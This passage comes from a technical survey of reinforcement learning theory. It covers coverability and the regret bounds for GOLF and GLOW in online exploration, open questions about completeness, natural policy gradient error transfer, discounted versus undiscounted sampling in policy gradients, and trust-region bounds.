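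$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

with a small ridge term added to the estimate of $\Sigma_\mu$.

The easier computation requires stronger assumptions. Subtracting the term can produce a function outside $\mathcal{F}$, so completeness for members of $\mathcal{F}$ is no longer enough. The usual assumption is that $\mathcal{T}f$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}$ for every function $f$, including those outside $\mathcal{F}$. Jiang and Xie show that, for a linear class, this assumption forces the transition probabilities to be linear in the features.

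Pessimistic value iteration also needs more coverage, because it subtracts uncertainty at each state-action pair before errors can cancel. In the previous section's example with a constant feature and a second feature that averages to zero, covering the mean feature vector gives a coefficient of 1. The method's squared coverage factor for the same policy is 101. The data must vary enough in every feature direction that $\pi'$ visits, even if the errors in some directions would cancel in its return.

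Pointwise uncertainty is hard to obtain with neural networks. A common heuristic treats the network's last layer as fixed features and applies the linear formula, but this has no guarantee. Another popular method penalizes $\log\big(\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_D(a\mid s)\big)$ to keep the learned policy's actions close to those of the logging policy. Jiang and Xie object that action ratios control coverage only through their product over the whole trajectory, which can be exponentially large. The logarithm is also a weak penalty, since an action that the policy takes 1% of the time, at 1,000 times its frequency in the data, adds only about 0.07 to the average.

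Robots and other systems with continuous actions pose a further difficulty because the learner usually trains a separate network to represent the policy. Both pessimistic algorithms improve the action distribution in each state independently, but changing a network to improve its actions in some states can worsen them in others. Maximizing the average of $f(s,\pi)$ over the data, which is the natural objective, can fail because the difference $f(s,\pi')-f(s,\pi)$ can be positive in some states and negative in others. The average of this difference over the data may be zero while its average over the states that $\pi'$ visits is large. The largest-ratio inequality doesn't help because it applies only to nonnegative errors. Jiang and Xie list an efficient method for such policy classes as an open problem.

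## Data that the learner collects itself

A learner that can act in the environment doesn't have to accept the coverage of a fixed dataset. In online reinforcement learning, it picks a policy, runs it for one episode, adds the trajectory to its data and picks the next policy. Let $\pi^{(t)}$ be the policy of episode $t$, $d_h^{(t)}$ its occupancy at step $h$, and $x$ a state-action pair. Before episode $t$, the sampling distribution is the mixture of the policies run so far,

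$$\mu_h^{(t)}(x) = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i<t}d_h^{(i)}(x),$$

and the target policy is $\pi^{(t)}$. To learn anything new, the learner often has to go somewhere new, and there the density ratio is infinite. In the second episode of a bandit problem, for example, it is infinite for every action except the one already tried.

The multiplicative bounds are therefore useless for a single early episode. But a pair cannot stay new for long once policies visit it, so the total error over many episodes can still be small. The usual measure of that total is the regret,

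$$\mathrm{Reg} = \sum_{t=1}^T\big(J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi^{(t)})\big).$$

### Coverability and cumulative reachability

How fast the learner runs out of new places depends on the environment. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with coverability, the smallest concentrability coefficient that any sampling distribution could achieve for a policy class $\Pi$:

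$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_H}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,h,\,x}\ \frac{d_h^\pi(x)}{\mu_h(x)}.$$

Let $m_h(x) = \max_{\pi\in\Pi}d_h^\pi(x)$ be the highest probability with which any policy in the class visits $x$ at step $h$. The sum of $m_h(x)$ over all pairs is called cumulative reachability, and its largest value over the steps equals coverability:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \max_h\sum_x m_h(x).$$

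Let $M_h=\sum_x m_h(x)$. If some $\mu_h$ keeps every ratio at or below $C$, then $m_h(x)\le C\mu_h(x)$ at every pair, and summing over pairs gives $M_h\le C$. If we choose $\mu_h(x)=m_h(x)/M_h$, every ratio is $M_h\,d_h^\pi(x)/m_h(x)$, which is at most $M_h$. So the smallest achievable bound on the ratios at step $h$ is $M_h$.

In a bandit with $K$ arms, for each arm there is a policy that pulls it with probability 1, so all $K$ terms are 1 and $C_{\mathrm{cov}}=K$. In the previous section's tree with 1,024 leaves, coverability is 1,024. Coverability never exceeds the number of state-action pairs.

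Cumulative reachability is smaller when policies overlap. Suppose there are ten policies, and at some step each visits a shared pair with probability 0.8 and its own private pair with probability 0.2. Cumulative reachability is then $0.8+10\times0.2=2.8$. The best $\mu_h$ puts about 0.29 on the shared pair and 0.07 on each private one. The learner can't collect such data, because every mixture of the ten policies puts 0.8 on the shared pair. The best mixture runs all ten equally often, which gives each private pair a probability of 0.02 and a ratio of $0.2/0.02=10$. The regret bound below still depends on 2.8 rather than 10.

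### Optimism in the GOLF algorithm

Xie and colleagues analyze GOLF, an algorithm that Jin and colleagues introduced in 2021. The analysis assumes that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, that every episode starts in the same state, and that the function class $\mathcal{F}$ is Bellman complete. The policy class contains the greedy policies of all functions in $\mathcal{F}$.

Like the pessimistic learner in the previous section, GOLF keeps a version space. After each episode it discards every function whose estimated squared Bellman error, summed over the records of any one step, exceeds a threshold of order $L=\log(TH|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)$. It then picks the remaining function with the highest predicted return, $f^{(t)}$, and runs that function's greedy policy. This optimism would be risky with a fixed dataset, because no new data would correct an overestimate. GOLF runs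 the policy whose return it may have overestimated, so it collects new data at the states and actions where the error matters.

Let $b_h^{(t)} = f_h^{(t)}-\mathcal{T}f_{h+1}^{(t)}$ be the Bellman error at step $h$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the version space always contains $Q^\star$, and for every episode and step

$$\sum_{i<t}\mathbb{E}_{d_h^{(i)}}\big[(b_h^{(t)})^2\big]\;\lesssim\;L.$$

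Because $Q^\star$ is among the candidates, the highest predicted return is at least $J(\pi^\star)$. The finite-horizon form of the telescoping identity then gives

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi^{(t)}) \;\le\; J_{f^{(t)}}(\pi^{(t)})-J(\pi^{(t)}) \;=\; \sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_{d_h^{(t)}}\big[b_h^{(t)}\big].$$

The best policy's occupancy no longer appears. The remaining step is to bound the average error on the current policy's occupancy by the squared error on the occupancies of earlier policies.

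### Burn-in and the potential argument

Fix a step $h$ and leave it out of the notation. Let $N_t(x)=\sum_{i<t}d^{(i)}(x)$ be the expected number of earlier visits to $x$. The pair is in its burn-in phase as long as $N_t(x)<m(x)$. (Xie and colleagues use the threshold $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\mu^\star(x)$, where $\mu^\star$ is the best sampling distribution. At the step with the largest cumulative reachability, this equals $m(x)$.)

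In a bandit, burn-in for an arm ends after one pull. For a state-action pair that no policy visits with probability above 0.01, burn-in can end after one episode, probably before the learner has seen the pair. This is not a problem because the guarantee on past errors concerns the occupancies of earlier policies, not the recorded visits.

Before the last burn-in episode for a pair $x$, the expected visits to $x$ total less than $m(x)$, and that episode adds at most $m(x)$. Bellman errors are at most 1, so over all episodes the pairs in burn-in contribute at most $\sum_x2m(x)\le2C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. This bound holds even if some pairs never leave burn-in.

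For the other pairs, multiply and divide by $\sqrt{N_t(x)}$ and apply Cauchy-Schwarz to the sum over episodes and pairs:

$$\sum_{t,x}d^{(t)}(x)\,b^{(t)}(x) \le \sqrt{\sum_{t,x}\frac{d^{(t)}(x)^2}{N_t(x)}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{t,x}N_t(x)\,b^{(t)}(x)^2},$$

where the sums on the left and in the first square root include only pairs past burn-in. The second square root is at most of order $\sqrt{TL}$ by the guarantee on past errors. The first contains the second moments of the density ratios, since without the restriction $\sum_xd^{(t)}(x)^2/N_t(x)$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\mu^{(t)}}[w^2]/(t-1)$ for the ratio $w$ of $d^{(t)}$ to $\mu^{(t)}$.

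To bound that sum, use $d^{(t)}(x)\le m(x)$ for one of the two factors in the numerator. After burn-in, $N_t(x)$ is also at least half of $N_t(x)+m(x)$, so

$$\sum_t\frac{d^{(t)}(x)^2}{N_t(x)} \le 2m(x)\sum_{t=1}^T u_t, \qquad u_t = \frac{d^{(t)}(x)}{N_t(x)+m(x)}.$$

Each $u_t$ lies between 0 and 1, where $u\le2\log(1+u)$. Since $1+u_t$ is the quotient of $N_{t+1}(x)+m(x)$ and $N_t(x)+m(x)$, the logarithms telescope:

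$$\sum_{t=1}^T u_t \le 2\log\frac{N_{T+1}(x)+m(x)}{m(x)} \le 2\log(T+1).$$

The sum over pairs is at most $4C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log(T+1)$. In a bandit, for example, an arm's second pull contributes 1 to the sum, its third ½, its fourth ⅓, and so on, for a total of about $\log T$ per arm.

Adding the contributions of all $H$ steps gives the regret bound of Xie and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{Reg}\;\lesssim\;H\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,T\,\log(TH|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)\,\log T}.$$

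The burn-in term is of lower order once $T$ exceeds $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. If the learner afterward picks one of its $T$ policies at random, its expected shortfall is $\mathrm{Reg}/T$, which falls like $1/\sqrt T$. For contextual bandits, where the state is drawn afresh each time and $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is at most the number of actions, no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

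With $C_{\mathrm{cov}}=100$, $H=20$, a million functions and $\delta=0.01$, the bound guarantees an average shortfall of 0.1 only after about 4 billion episodes, if the hidden constant is one. GOLF also has to search the whole version space for the most optimistic function, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently for general function classes.

The proof uses coverability only to limit how much an error can grow between past policies and the next one. Xie and colleagues isolate this growth in the sequential extrapolation coefficient, the largest possible value at any step of

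$$\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^{(t)}}[b^{(t)}]\big)^2}{\max\big\{1,\ \sum_{i<t}\mathbb{E}_{d^{(i)}}[(b^{(t)})^2]\big\}}$$

over all sequences of policies and of Bellman errors from the class. Each term resembles $C^{\mathrm{avg}}$, with all earlier episodes as the data. The coefficient is at most of order $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log T$ and can replace that product in the regret bound. It can be much smaller when the function class restricts the possible errors.

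### Why the error has to be squared

Algorithms that constrain the average Bellman error under each past policy don't need completeness, because positive and negative noise cancels in the average. Positive and negative Bellman errors also cancel, so the average can be small even when individual errors are large.

In one example game, the learner sees how 1,000 fair coins landed, bets on heads or tails, and wins 1 if the bet matches one particular coin. That coin is the same in every episode, but the learner doesn't know which one it is. Candidate $f_j$ predicts a win exactly when the bet matches coin $j$, and policy $\pi_j$ always bets on the face that coin $j$ shows. There are $2^{1000}$ possible states, but $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is at most 2, because a policy controls only the choice between two bets.

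Suppose the learner runs $\pi_i$ for a wrong coin $i$ and wins half the time. Candidate $f_i$ predicted a win every time, so its average error is ½. Every other wrong candidate $f_j$ predicted a win half the time, so its average error is zero even though half its predictions were wrong. If the learner looks only at average errors, each policy rules out only its own candidate, and finding the right coin can take 999 failed policies. The squared error of every wrong candidate is ½ under any of these policies, so a learner that uses squared errors eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates in each episode. After 20 episodes, there is a 99.9% chance that only the right one remains.

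Xie and colleagues prove a similar separation for a two-step problem with $d$ possible states of irrelevant noise. OLIVE, an earlier algorithm based on average errors, needs a number of trajectories proportional to $d$, while GOLF's regret depends only on $\log d$. The proof above uses squared errors in the sum $\sum_{t,x}N_t(x)\,b^{(t)}(x)^2$, whose terms are all nonnegative, so a small total rules out large errors at frequently visited pairs.

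### Images and background noise

Coverability doesn't increase when the learner sees images instead of the underlying states, provided that each image can come from only one state. The image probabilities cancel, as they did for the robot in the previous section. Noise that persists over time is harder to handle. Suppose a television is playing in the robot's room. The robot can't affect the program, but it can react to it, for example by going left whenever the screen is red. Its position then becomes correlated with the program, and the policies can produce many more joint distributions over the two.

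Cumulative reachability still stays the same. For any fixed history of the program, the robot's policy is a policy for moving around the grid, so it reaches cell $z$ and takes action $a$ with probability at most $m(z,a)$. The joint probability of $z$, $a$ and program state $\xi$ is therefore at most $\Pr(\xi)\,m(z,a)$. The probabilities of the program states sum to one, so with 25 cells and four moves, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is still at most 100. Older complexity measures such as Bellman rank can be arbitrarily large in such environments.

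However, the regret bound also requires completeness, and Xie and colleagues don't know how to construct a complete class for every problem of this kind. They call the result a "luckiness" guarantee, meaning that GOLF succeeds if the class happens to be complete.

### Weaker coverage conditions fail

With pessimism, an offline guarantee can require coverage of only the best policy. The corresponding condition for exploration would be that some distribution covers the best policy. Every environment satisfies this condition, because taking $\mu=d^{\pi^\star}$ gives a ratio of 1. This includes the tree, where a learner may need to try a large share of the leaves.

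(Even offline, coverage of the best policy is enough only with a suitable function class. The version-space guarantee assumed that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the Q function of every policy. For general function classes, *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) shows that realizability of $Q^\star$ together with completeness is not sufficient.)

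Xie and colleagues show that a more promising condition, a version of $C^{\mathrm{sq}}$ that covers all policies, also fails. It requires a distribution $\mu$ such that, for every function and policy, the mean squared Bellman error summed over the steps is at most $C$ times as large under the policy's distribution as under $\mu$. Their counterexample is a binary tree in which a single action at a single leaf earns a reward of 1. The candidate functions form a complete class, and each assigns 1 to one state-action pair per step and 0 to the rest.

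Let $\mu$ be the occupancy of the best policy. A wrong candidate has a last step at which it marks the wrong pair. Its marks at all later steps are correct, so the Bellman error on the best path at that step is 1. The summed squared error is then at least 1 under $\mu$ and at most $H$ under any other policy, so $C\le H$. But an online learner gets no reward until it finds the right leaf, which takes a number of episodes exponential in $H$. It has to find the best path, which an offline dataset with this coverage would already contain. Xie and colleagues caution that their condition sums errors over the steps, and that it is unclear whether requiring coverage at each step separately would also fail.

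### Truncated density ratios

A learner with a class $\mathcal{W}$ of density ratios can avoid assuming completeness, as Xie and Jiang's method does for a fixed dataset. *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Foster and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to exploration with an algorithm called GLOW. Like GOLF, GLOW is optimistic, but it keeps the functions whose average Bellman error on past data is small under every weighting in $\mathcal{W}$.

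Infinite ratios are the main obstacle, and the proof removes them by adding the current policy to the mixture. If $\mu^{(t+1)}$ is the mixture of the first $t$ policies, then $w_t=d^{(t)}/\mu^{(t+1)}$ is at most $t$, and it equals $t$ at pairs that no earlier policy visits. This is still too large for reliable estimates, so GLOW caps every ratio at $\kappa t$ for a small constant $\kappa$. At each step, since Bellman errors are at most 1,

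$$\mathbb{E}_{d^{(t)}}[b^{(t)}] \le \mathbb{E}_{\mu^{(t+1)}}\big[\min\{w_t,\kappa t\}\,b^{(t)}\big] + \Pr{}_{d^{(t)}}\big[w_t\ge\kappa t\big].$$

The last term is the loss from truncation. It may be close to 1 in an episode that explores new territory. By Markov's inequality it is at most

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^{(t)}}[w_t]}{\kappa t} = \frac1\kappa\sum_x\frac{d^{(t)}(x)^2}{\sum_{i\le t}d^{(i)}(x)},$$

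and a potential argument like the one for GOLF bounds the sum over all episodes by order $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log T/\kappa$. The capped term contributes a statistical error of order $\kappa TL'$, where $L'=\log(|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{W}|/\delta)$, plus a variance term that the same argument controls. Choosing $\kappa=\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}/(TL')}$ balances these errors and gives a regret of order $H\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}TL'}$, up to logarithms. For example, with $C_{\mathrm{cov}}=100$, a million episodes and $L'=40$, $\kappa$ is about 0.0016. In episode 100,000 the cap is about 158, while the ratio at a completely new pair is 100,000.

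In the coin game, weighting the records from $\pi_i$ by the ratio of $d^{\pi_j}$ to $d^{\pi_i}$ keeps the episodes where coins $i$ and $j$ agreed and drops the others. In the remaining half, $f_j$ always predicted a win and was right half the time, so the weighting raises its average error from zero to ¼. Under $\pi_j$ the error would be ½, and the other ¼ comes from bets that $\pi_i$ never makes.

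This regret bound requires $\mathcal{W}$ to contain the ratio of every policy's occupancy to that of every mixture of policies. The learner then needs on the order of $H^2C_{\mathrm{cov}}L'/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$. If $\mathcal{W}$ contains only ratios between the occupancies of single policies, the number rises to order $H^4C_{\mathrm{cov}}^2L'/\varepsilon^4$.

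GLOW also takes too much computation to run. Amortila and colleagues therefore study learners that start with an offline dataset covering a good policy and repeatedly run an offline algorithm on all the data collected so far, without explicit optimism. The learner's own episodes gradually cover the policies that the algorithm proposes.

### Whether completeness is necessary

In 2022 Xie and colleagues left open whether coverability and realizability of $Q^\star$ are enough without completeness. Amortila and colleagues asked again in 2024, and the question appears to be unanswered as of late 2026. Recent work on related problems still assumes both coverability and completeness, including Chen and colleagues' algorithm for learning from total rewards, a bound in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025), and *Towards Differentially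 Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026).

Coverability suffices under the stronger assumption that the learner has a class of full environment models that includes the true one, although the regret then depends on the number of models. It does not suffice under the weaker assumption that the learner has only a class of policies and no value functions. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this negative result from an earlier lower bound.

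Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, conjecture that coverability and realizability of $Q^\star$ are not enough, by analogy with offline learning, where concentrability and realizability alone are known to be insufficient. But they prove that coverability and realizability of $Q^\star$ are enough if the learner can return to any state it has already visited, as many simulators allow.

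SimGolf follows GOLF but draws $K$ next states for each visited pair and averages their targets. Averaging divides the variance that biases the squared loss by $K$, so the algorithm doesn't need a second function to estimate it. Over $N$ rounds the remaining variance adds up to order $N/K$, and a $K$ nearly proportional to $N$ keeps the sum below the version space's threshold. The extra draws raise the sample complexity to order $H^5C_{\mathrm{cov}}^2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/\varepsilon^4$, up to logarithms. If the conjecture is right, some problems are tractable with such a simulator but intractable for a learner that must start every episode from the beginning.

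## Policy gradients, trust regions and imitation

The learners in the previous sections fit a value function and derive a policy from it. Many practical methods instead adjust a policy in small steps or train it to copy an expert. These methods also measure error on the states one policy visits, while the resulting loss depends on the states another policy visits.

### Natural policy gradient as a regression

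A policy-gradient method describes the policy by a parameter vector $\theta$ and moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises the return fastest. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ is the gain from taking action $a$ once before following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. In terms of the advantage, the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

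Equal changes in $\theta$ can change the action probabilities by very different amounts. The natural policy gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the matrix $F=\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\nabla\log\pi\,\nabla\log\pi^\top]$. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, analyze this method as a regression. It fits the advantages with a linear function of $\nabla\log\pi$ by minimizing

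$$L(u;d) = \mathbb{E}_{d}\Big[\big(A^\pi(s,a)-u^\top\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big)^2\Big]$$

at $d=d^\pi$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $Fu=\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[A^\pi\nabla\log\pi]=(1-\gamma)\nabla J$, so the least-squares solution $u$ points in the direction of the natural gradient.

The simplest case is a log-linear policy, with $\pi(a\mid s)$ proportional to $e^{\theta^\top\phi(s,a)}$ for a vector of $D$ features $\phi$. Then $\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$ is the centered feature vector $\psi(s,a)$, which is $\phi(s,a)$ minus its average over actions drawn from $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$. A step from $\theta$ to $\theta+\eta u$ multiplies each action probability by $e^{\eta u^\top\phi(s,a)}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Pessimistic soft policy iteration uses the same exponential update, with a pessimistic value function in the exponent.

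### Where the regression error counts

Let $\pi_t$ be the policy in iteration $t$, $u_t$ the fitted vector, and $\pi'$ any comparison policy. By the performance-difference lemma,

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi_t) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi'}}\big[u_t^\top\psi_t\big] + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi'}}\big[A^{\pi_t}-u_t^\top\psi_t\big].$$

The first term is the advantage that the fitted function predicts for the actions of $\pi'$. The update raises the probability of actions with a high predicted advantage, so when this term is large, $\pi_{t+1}$ moves toward $\pi'$. If feature vectors have length at most $B$ and $u_t$ has length at most $W$, then $\eta u_t^\top\psi_t$ exceeds the increase in $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ by at most $\eta^2B^2W^2/2$. Averaged over $d^{\pi'}$, this increase is the drop in the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $\pi'$ to the current policy. The divergence is never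 negative, and it starts at no more than $\log|\mathcal{A}|$ if the first policy is uniform. With the best step size, the first term therefore averages at most $\frac{BW}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal{A}|/T}$ over $T$ iterations.

More iterations do not remove the second term. It is the regression error averaged over the occupancy of $\pi'$, although the regression ran on pairs that $\pi_t$ visited. To bound it, let $u_t^*$ be the best vector on the distribution where the regression ran, and split the error into two parts:

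$$\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi'}}\big[A^{\pi_t}-u_t^\top\psi_t\big] = \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi'}}\big[A^{\pi_t}-u_t^{*\top}\psi_t\big]+\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi'}}\big[(u_t^*-u_t)^\top\psi_t\big].$$

The first part is at most the square root of the transfer error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}=L(u_t^*;d^{\pi'})$, which is the loss on the comparison policy's occupancy of the regressor that is best on the sampling distribution. The transfer error is zero if the features can represent the advantages exactly, as in a small table with one feature for each state-action pair.

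The second part comes from having finite data, and it is linear in the features. Suppose the learner can start its trajectories from a distribution $\nu$ over state-action pairs. The relative condition number compares the features under $\pi'$ with those under $\nu$:

$$\kappa = \max_v\frac{v^\top\Sigma_{\pi'}v}{v^\top\Sigma_\nu v}.$$

This is the linear form of $C^{\mathrm{sq}}$, with $\nu$ as the data. If $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}$ is the excess loss of $u_t$ over $u_t^*$ on the sampling distribution, the second part is at most $\sqrt{\kappa\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}/(1-\gamma)}$. Together, these steps give the guarantee of Agarwal and colleagues for the best policy among the $T$ iterations:

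$$\min_t\{J(\pi')-J(\pi_t)\} \le \frac{BW}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log|\mathcal{A}|}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}}+\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

(With random data, the bound holds in expectation.)

### The starting distribution

The extra factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ under the middle square root appears because the regression data come from running $\pi_t$ after a start from $\nu$, and not from $\nu$ itself. Write $d_\nu^{\pi_t}$ for that occupancy. Keeping only the first step of each trajectory gives

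$$d_\nu^{\pi_t}(x) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\Pr[x_k=x\mid x_0\sim\nu] \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\,\nu(x).$$

So for every pair $x$ and every policy $\pi_t$,

$$\frac{d^{\pi'}(x)}{d_\nu^{\pi_t}(x)} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{d^{\pi'}(x)}{\nu(x)} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left\|\frac{d^{\pi'}}{\nu}\right\|_\infty .$$

The norm on the right is the distribution mismatch coefficient, the largest ratio of the comparison policy's occupancy to the starting distribution. By the largest-ratio inequality, the transfer error is at most $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\|d^{\pi'}/\nu\|_\infty$ times $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{approx}}$. Here $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{approx}}$ is the loss of $u_t^*$ on the distribution where the learner fitted it.

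This step is exact if no trajectory visits the worst pair after the first step. It is loose if $\pi_t$ leaves $\nu$ unchanged, because then $d_\nu^{\pi_t}=\nu$ and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is unnecessary.

The bound weights estimation error and approximation error very differently. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, $\kappa=10$, the mismatch coefficient is 1,000, and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{approx}}$ are both 0.00001. If returns are at most 10, estimation error contributes 0.32 to the bound and approximation error contributes 3.2. More data reduce only the contribution from estimation error. Agarwal and colleagues call the step from transfer error to mismatch coefficient crude, and note that learned functions often transfer to new distributions much better than the worst case suggests.

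Like single-policy concentrability, the mismatch coefficient can equal 1 in any environment. Setting $\nu=d^{\pi'}$ achieves this and makes the total factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy the algorithm produces, but it requires knowing which states a good policy visits.

### Why an exploratory start helps

Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which the learner starts far from the reward. It starts at one end of a chain of $H+2$ states, the reward is at the other end, and one of four actions in each state leads toward it. For $\gamma=H/(H+1)$ and $H=600$, their result implies that any policy that gives this action a positive probability below ¼ in every state has an exact gradient of length below $10^{-71}$, although its return is at least 75 below the best. The policy reaches the reward so rarely that changing it slightly makes almost no difference to its return, so a learner that stops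 when the gradient is small would stop immediately.

Starting from all 602 states equally often changes this. The mismatch coefficient is then at most 602, and a small gradient does imply a good policy. The argument uses the largest advantage in each state, $\max_aA^\pi(s,a)$, which is never negative, so the largest-ratio inequality applies:

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^\star}}\big[\max_aA^\pi(s,a)\big] \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left\|\frac{d^{\pi^\star}}{\nu}\right\|_\infty\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\nu^\pi}\big[\max_aA^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

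All the distributions here are over states. If the policy can change its actions in each state independently, the last average, divided by $1-\gamma$, is the largest first-order gain that the gradient can give. A policy network often can't change its actions independently, and its gradient may be zero even when this average is large.

If the learner knows the exact advantage of every state-action pair, the bound for the natural gradient doesn't contain the coefficient, because there is no regression error to transfer from one distribution to another. From any starting distribution, the method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return after at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ iterations, which is 2,000 for $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The ratios reappear in the bound when the learner has to estimate advantages from the pairs it visits.

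With linear features, a good starting distribution $\nu$ can be chosen without knowing the best policy. Agarwal and colleagues show that some $\nu$ on at most $D^2$ state-action pairs always gives $\kappa\le D$. They construct this $\nu$ from the smallest ellipsoid that contains all feature vectors, which yields $\phi^\top\Sigma_\nu^{-1}\phi\le D$ for every feature vector $\phi$. By Cauchy-Schwarz, $(v^\top\phi)^2\le D\,v^\top\Sigma_\nu v$, and averaging over $d^{\pi'}$ gives the bound on $\kappa$. The construction applies to a variant that fits Q values on uncentered features, because centered features change with the policy. The variant's guarantee has an extra factor of order $|\mathcal{A}|$ under the square roots.

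The learner must be able to start episodes from pairs drawn from $\nu$. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, studied a similar setting, where the learner can restart from one fixed distribution over states but otherwise has to follow the environment. This is much weaker access than a simulator that can start from any chosen state would give. For example, a robotics team might be able to place a robot by hand in a few dozen positions.

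To sample from $d_\nu^\pi$, Agarwal and colleagues run the policy from a start drawn from $\nu$, stop with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and take the state-action pair where the run stops. They then continue the run from that pair with the same stopping probability, and the undiscounted sum of rewards from there is an unbiased estimate of the pair's Q value. Each sampled pair and its estimate take $2/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, and the method discards the steps before the sampled pair.

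### Gradients without the discount weighting

Most practical algorithms keep all the steps and weight them equally. Methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) store the visited states and draw training batches uniformly from them. They therefore sample from the undiscounted state distribution $\tilde d^\pi$, while the policy gradient requires the discounted occupancy $d^\pi$.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, study the effect of this mismatch. For small tables of states with separate action probabilities in each, they prove that the uncorrected method still converges to the best return. Their proof assumes that every state has a positive starting probability. A 2026 revision also derives how fast both methods converge when each state has a single best action. The limiting ratio of the uncorrected method's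 loss to that of the exact method, with equal step sizes, is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_s\frac{d^{\pi^\star}(s)}{\tilde d^{\pi^\star}(s)}.$$

The more weight the updates give a state, the faster the probability of its bad actions falls. After many iterations, each state's contribution to the loss is proportional to its discounted occupancy divided by that weight. All states contribute equally under the correct weights, but under the undiscounted weights each state's contribution is proportional to its density ratio, which is why the formula averages these ratios over states.

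In a two-state example with $\gamma=0.7$, the process spends 80% of its time in the first state in the long run under any policy. If it starts there 99% of the time, the discounted occupancy is (0.92, 0.08), the density ratios are 1.15 and 0.40, and their average is 0.775. The uncorrected method therefore has a smaller loss than the exact one. If the process starts in the second state 99% of the time, the density ratios are 0.38 and 3.49, and the uncorrected method's loss is 1.936 times the exact method's. In a 4×4 gridworld, two starting distributions give loss ratios of 0.791 and 1.083.

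The mismatch shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the starting state's influence on the state distribution decays at a fixed rate, the total variation distance between $d^\pi$ and $\tilde d^\pi$ is at most proportional to $1-\gamma$. The constant of proportionality is large if that influence lasts much longer than the effective horizon. In the two-state example with the unfavorable start, the distance falls from 0.50 at $\gamma=0.7$ to 0.03 at $\gamma=0.99$, and the loss ratio falls from 1.936 to 1.06. For neural networks, Wang and colleagues have no comparable guarantee of reaching the best return. In their experiments on three small control tasks, the two methods generally behaved more alike as $\gamma$ increased, and the uncorrected method sometimes learned faster at lower $\gamma$.

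### Trust regions

A trust-region method limits how far each update can move the policy. The advantage estimates come from the current policy $\pi$, but the return of a new policy $\pi'$ depends on the states that $\pi'$ visits. Write $A^\pi(s,\pi')$ for the average advantage of the actions that $\pi'$ takes in state $s$. The performance-difference lemma says that the gain is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'}}[A^\pi(s,\pi')]$. Since the learner only has states from $d^\pi$, it maximizes

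$$G(\pi') = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[A^\pi(s,\pi')\big].$$

A density ratio could bound the difference, but the additive inequality holds even if $\pi'$ reaches states that $\pi$ does not visit. It bounds the difference by $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\max_s|A^\pi(s,\pi')|$ times the total variation distance between the two state distributions. The remaining step is to show that similar policies have similar state distributions.

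By the balance equation for occupancies, two policies with the same starting distribution can have different state distributions only because earlier visits differed or because the policies chose different actions in the same state. Moving two distributions one step forward under the same policy can't increase the distance between them. This gives

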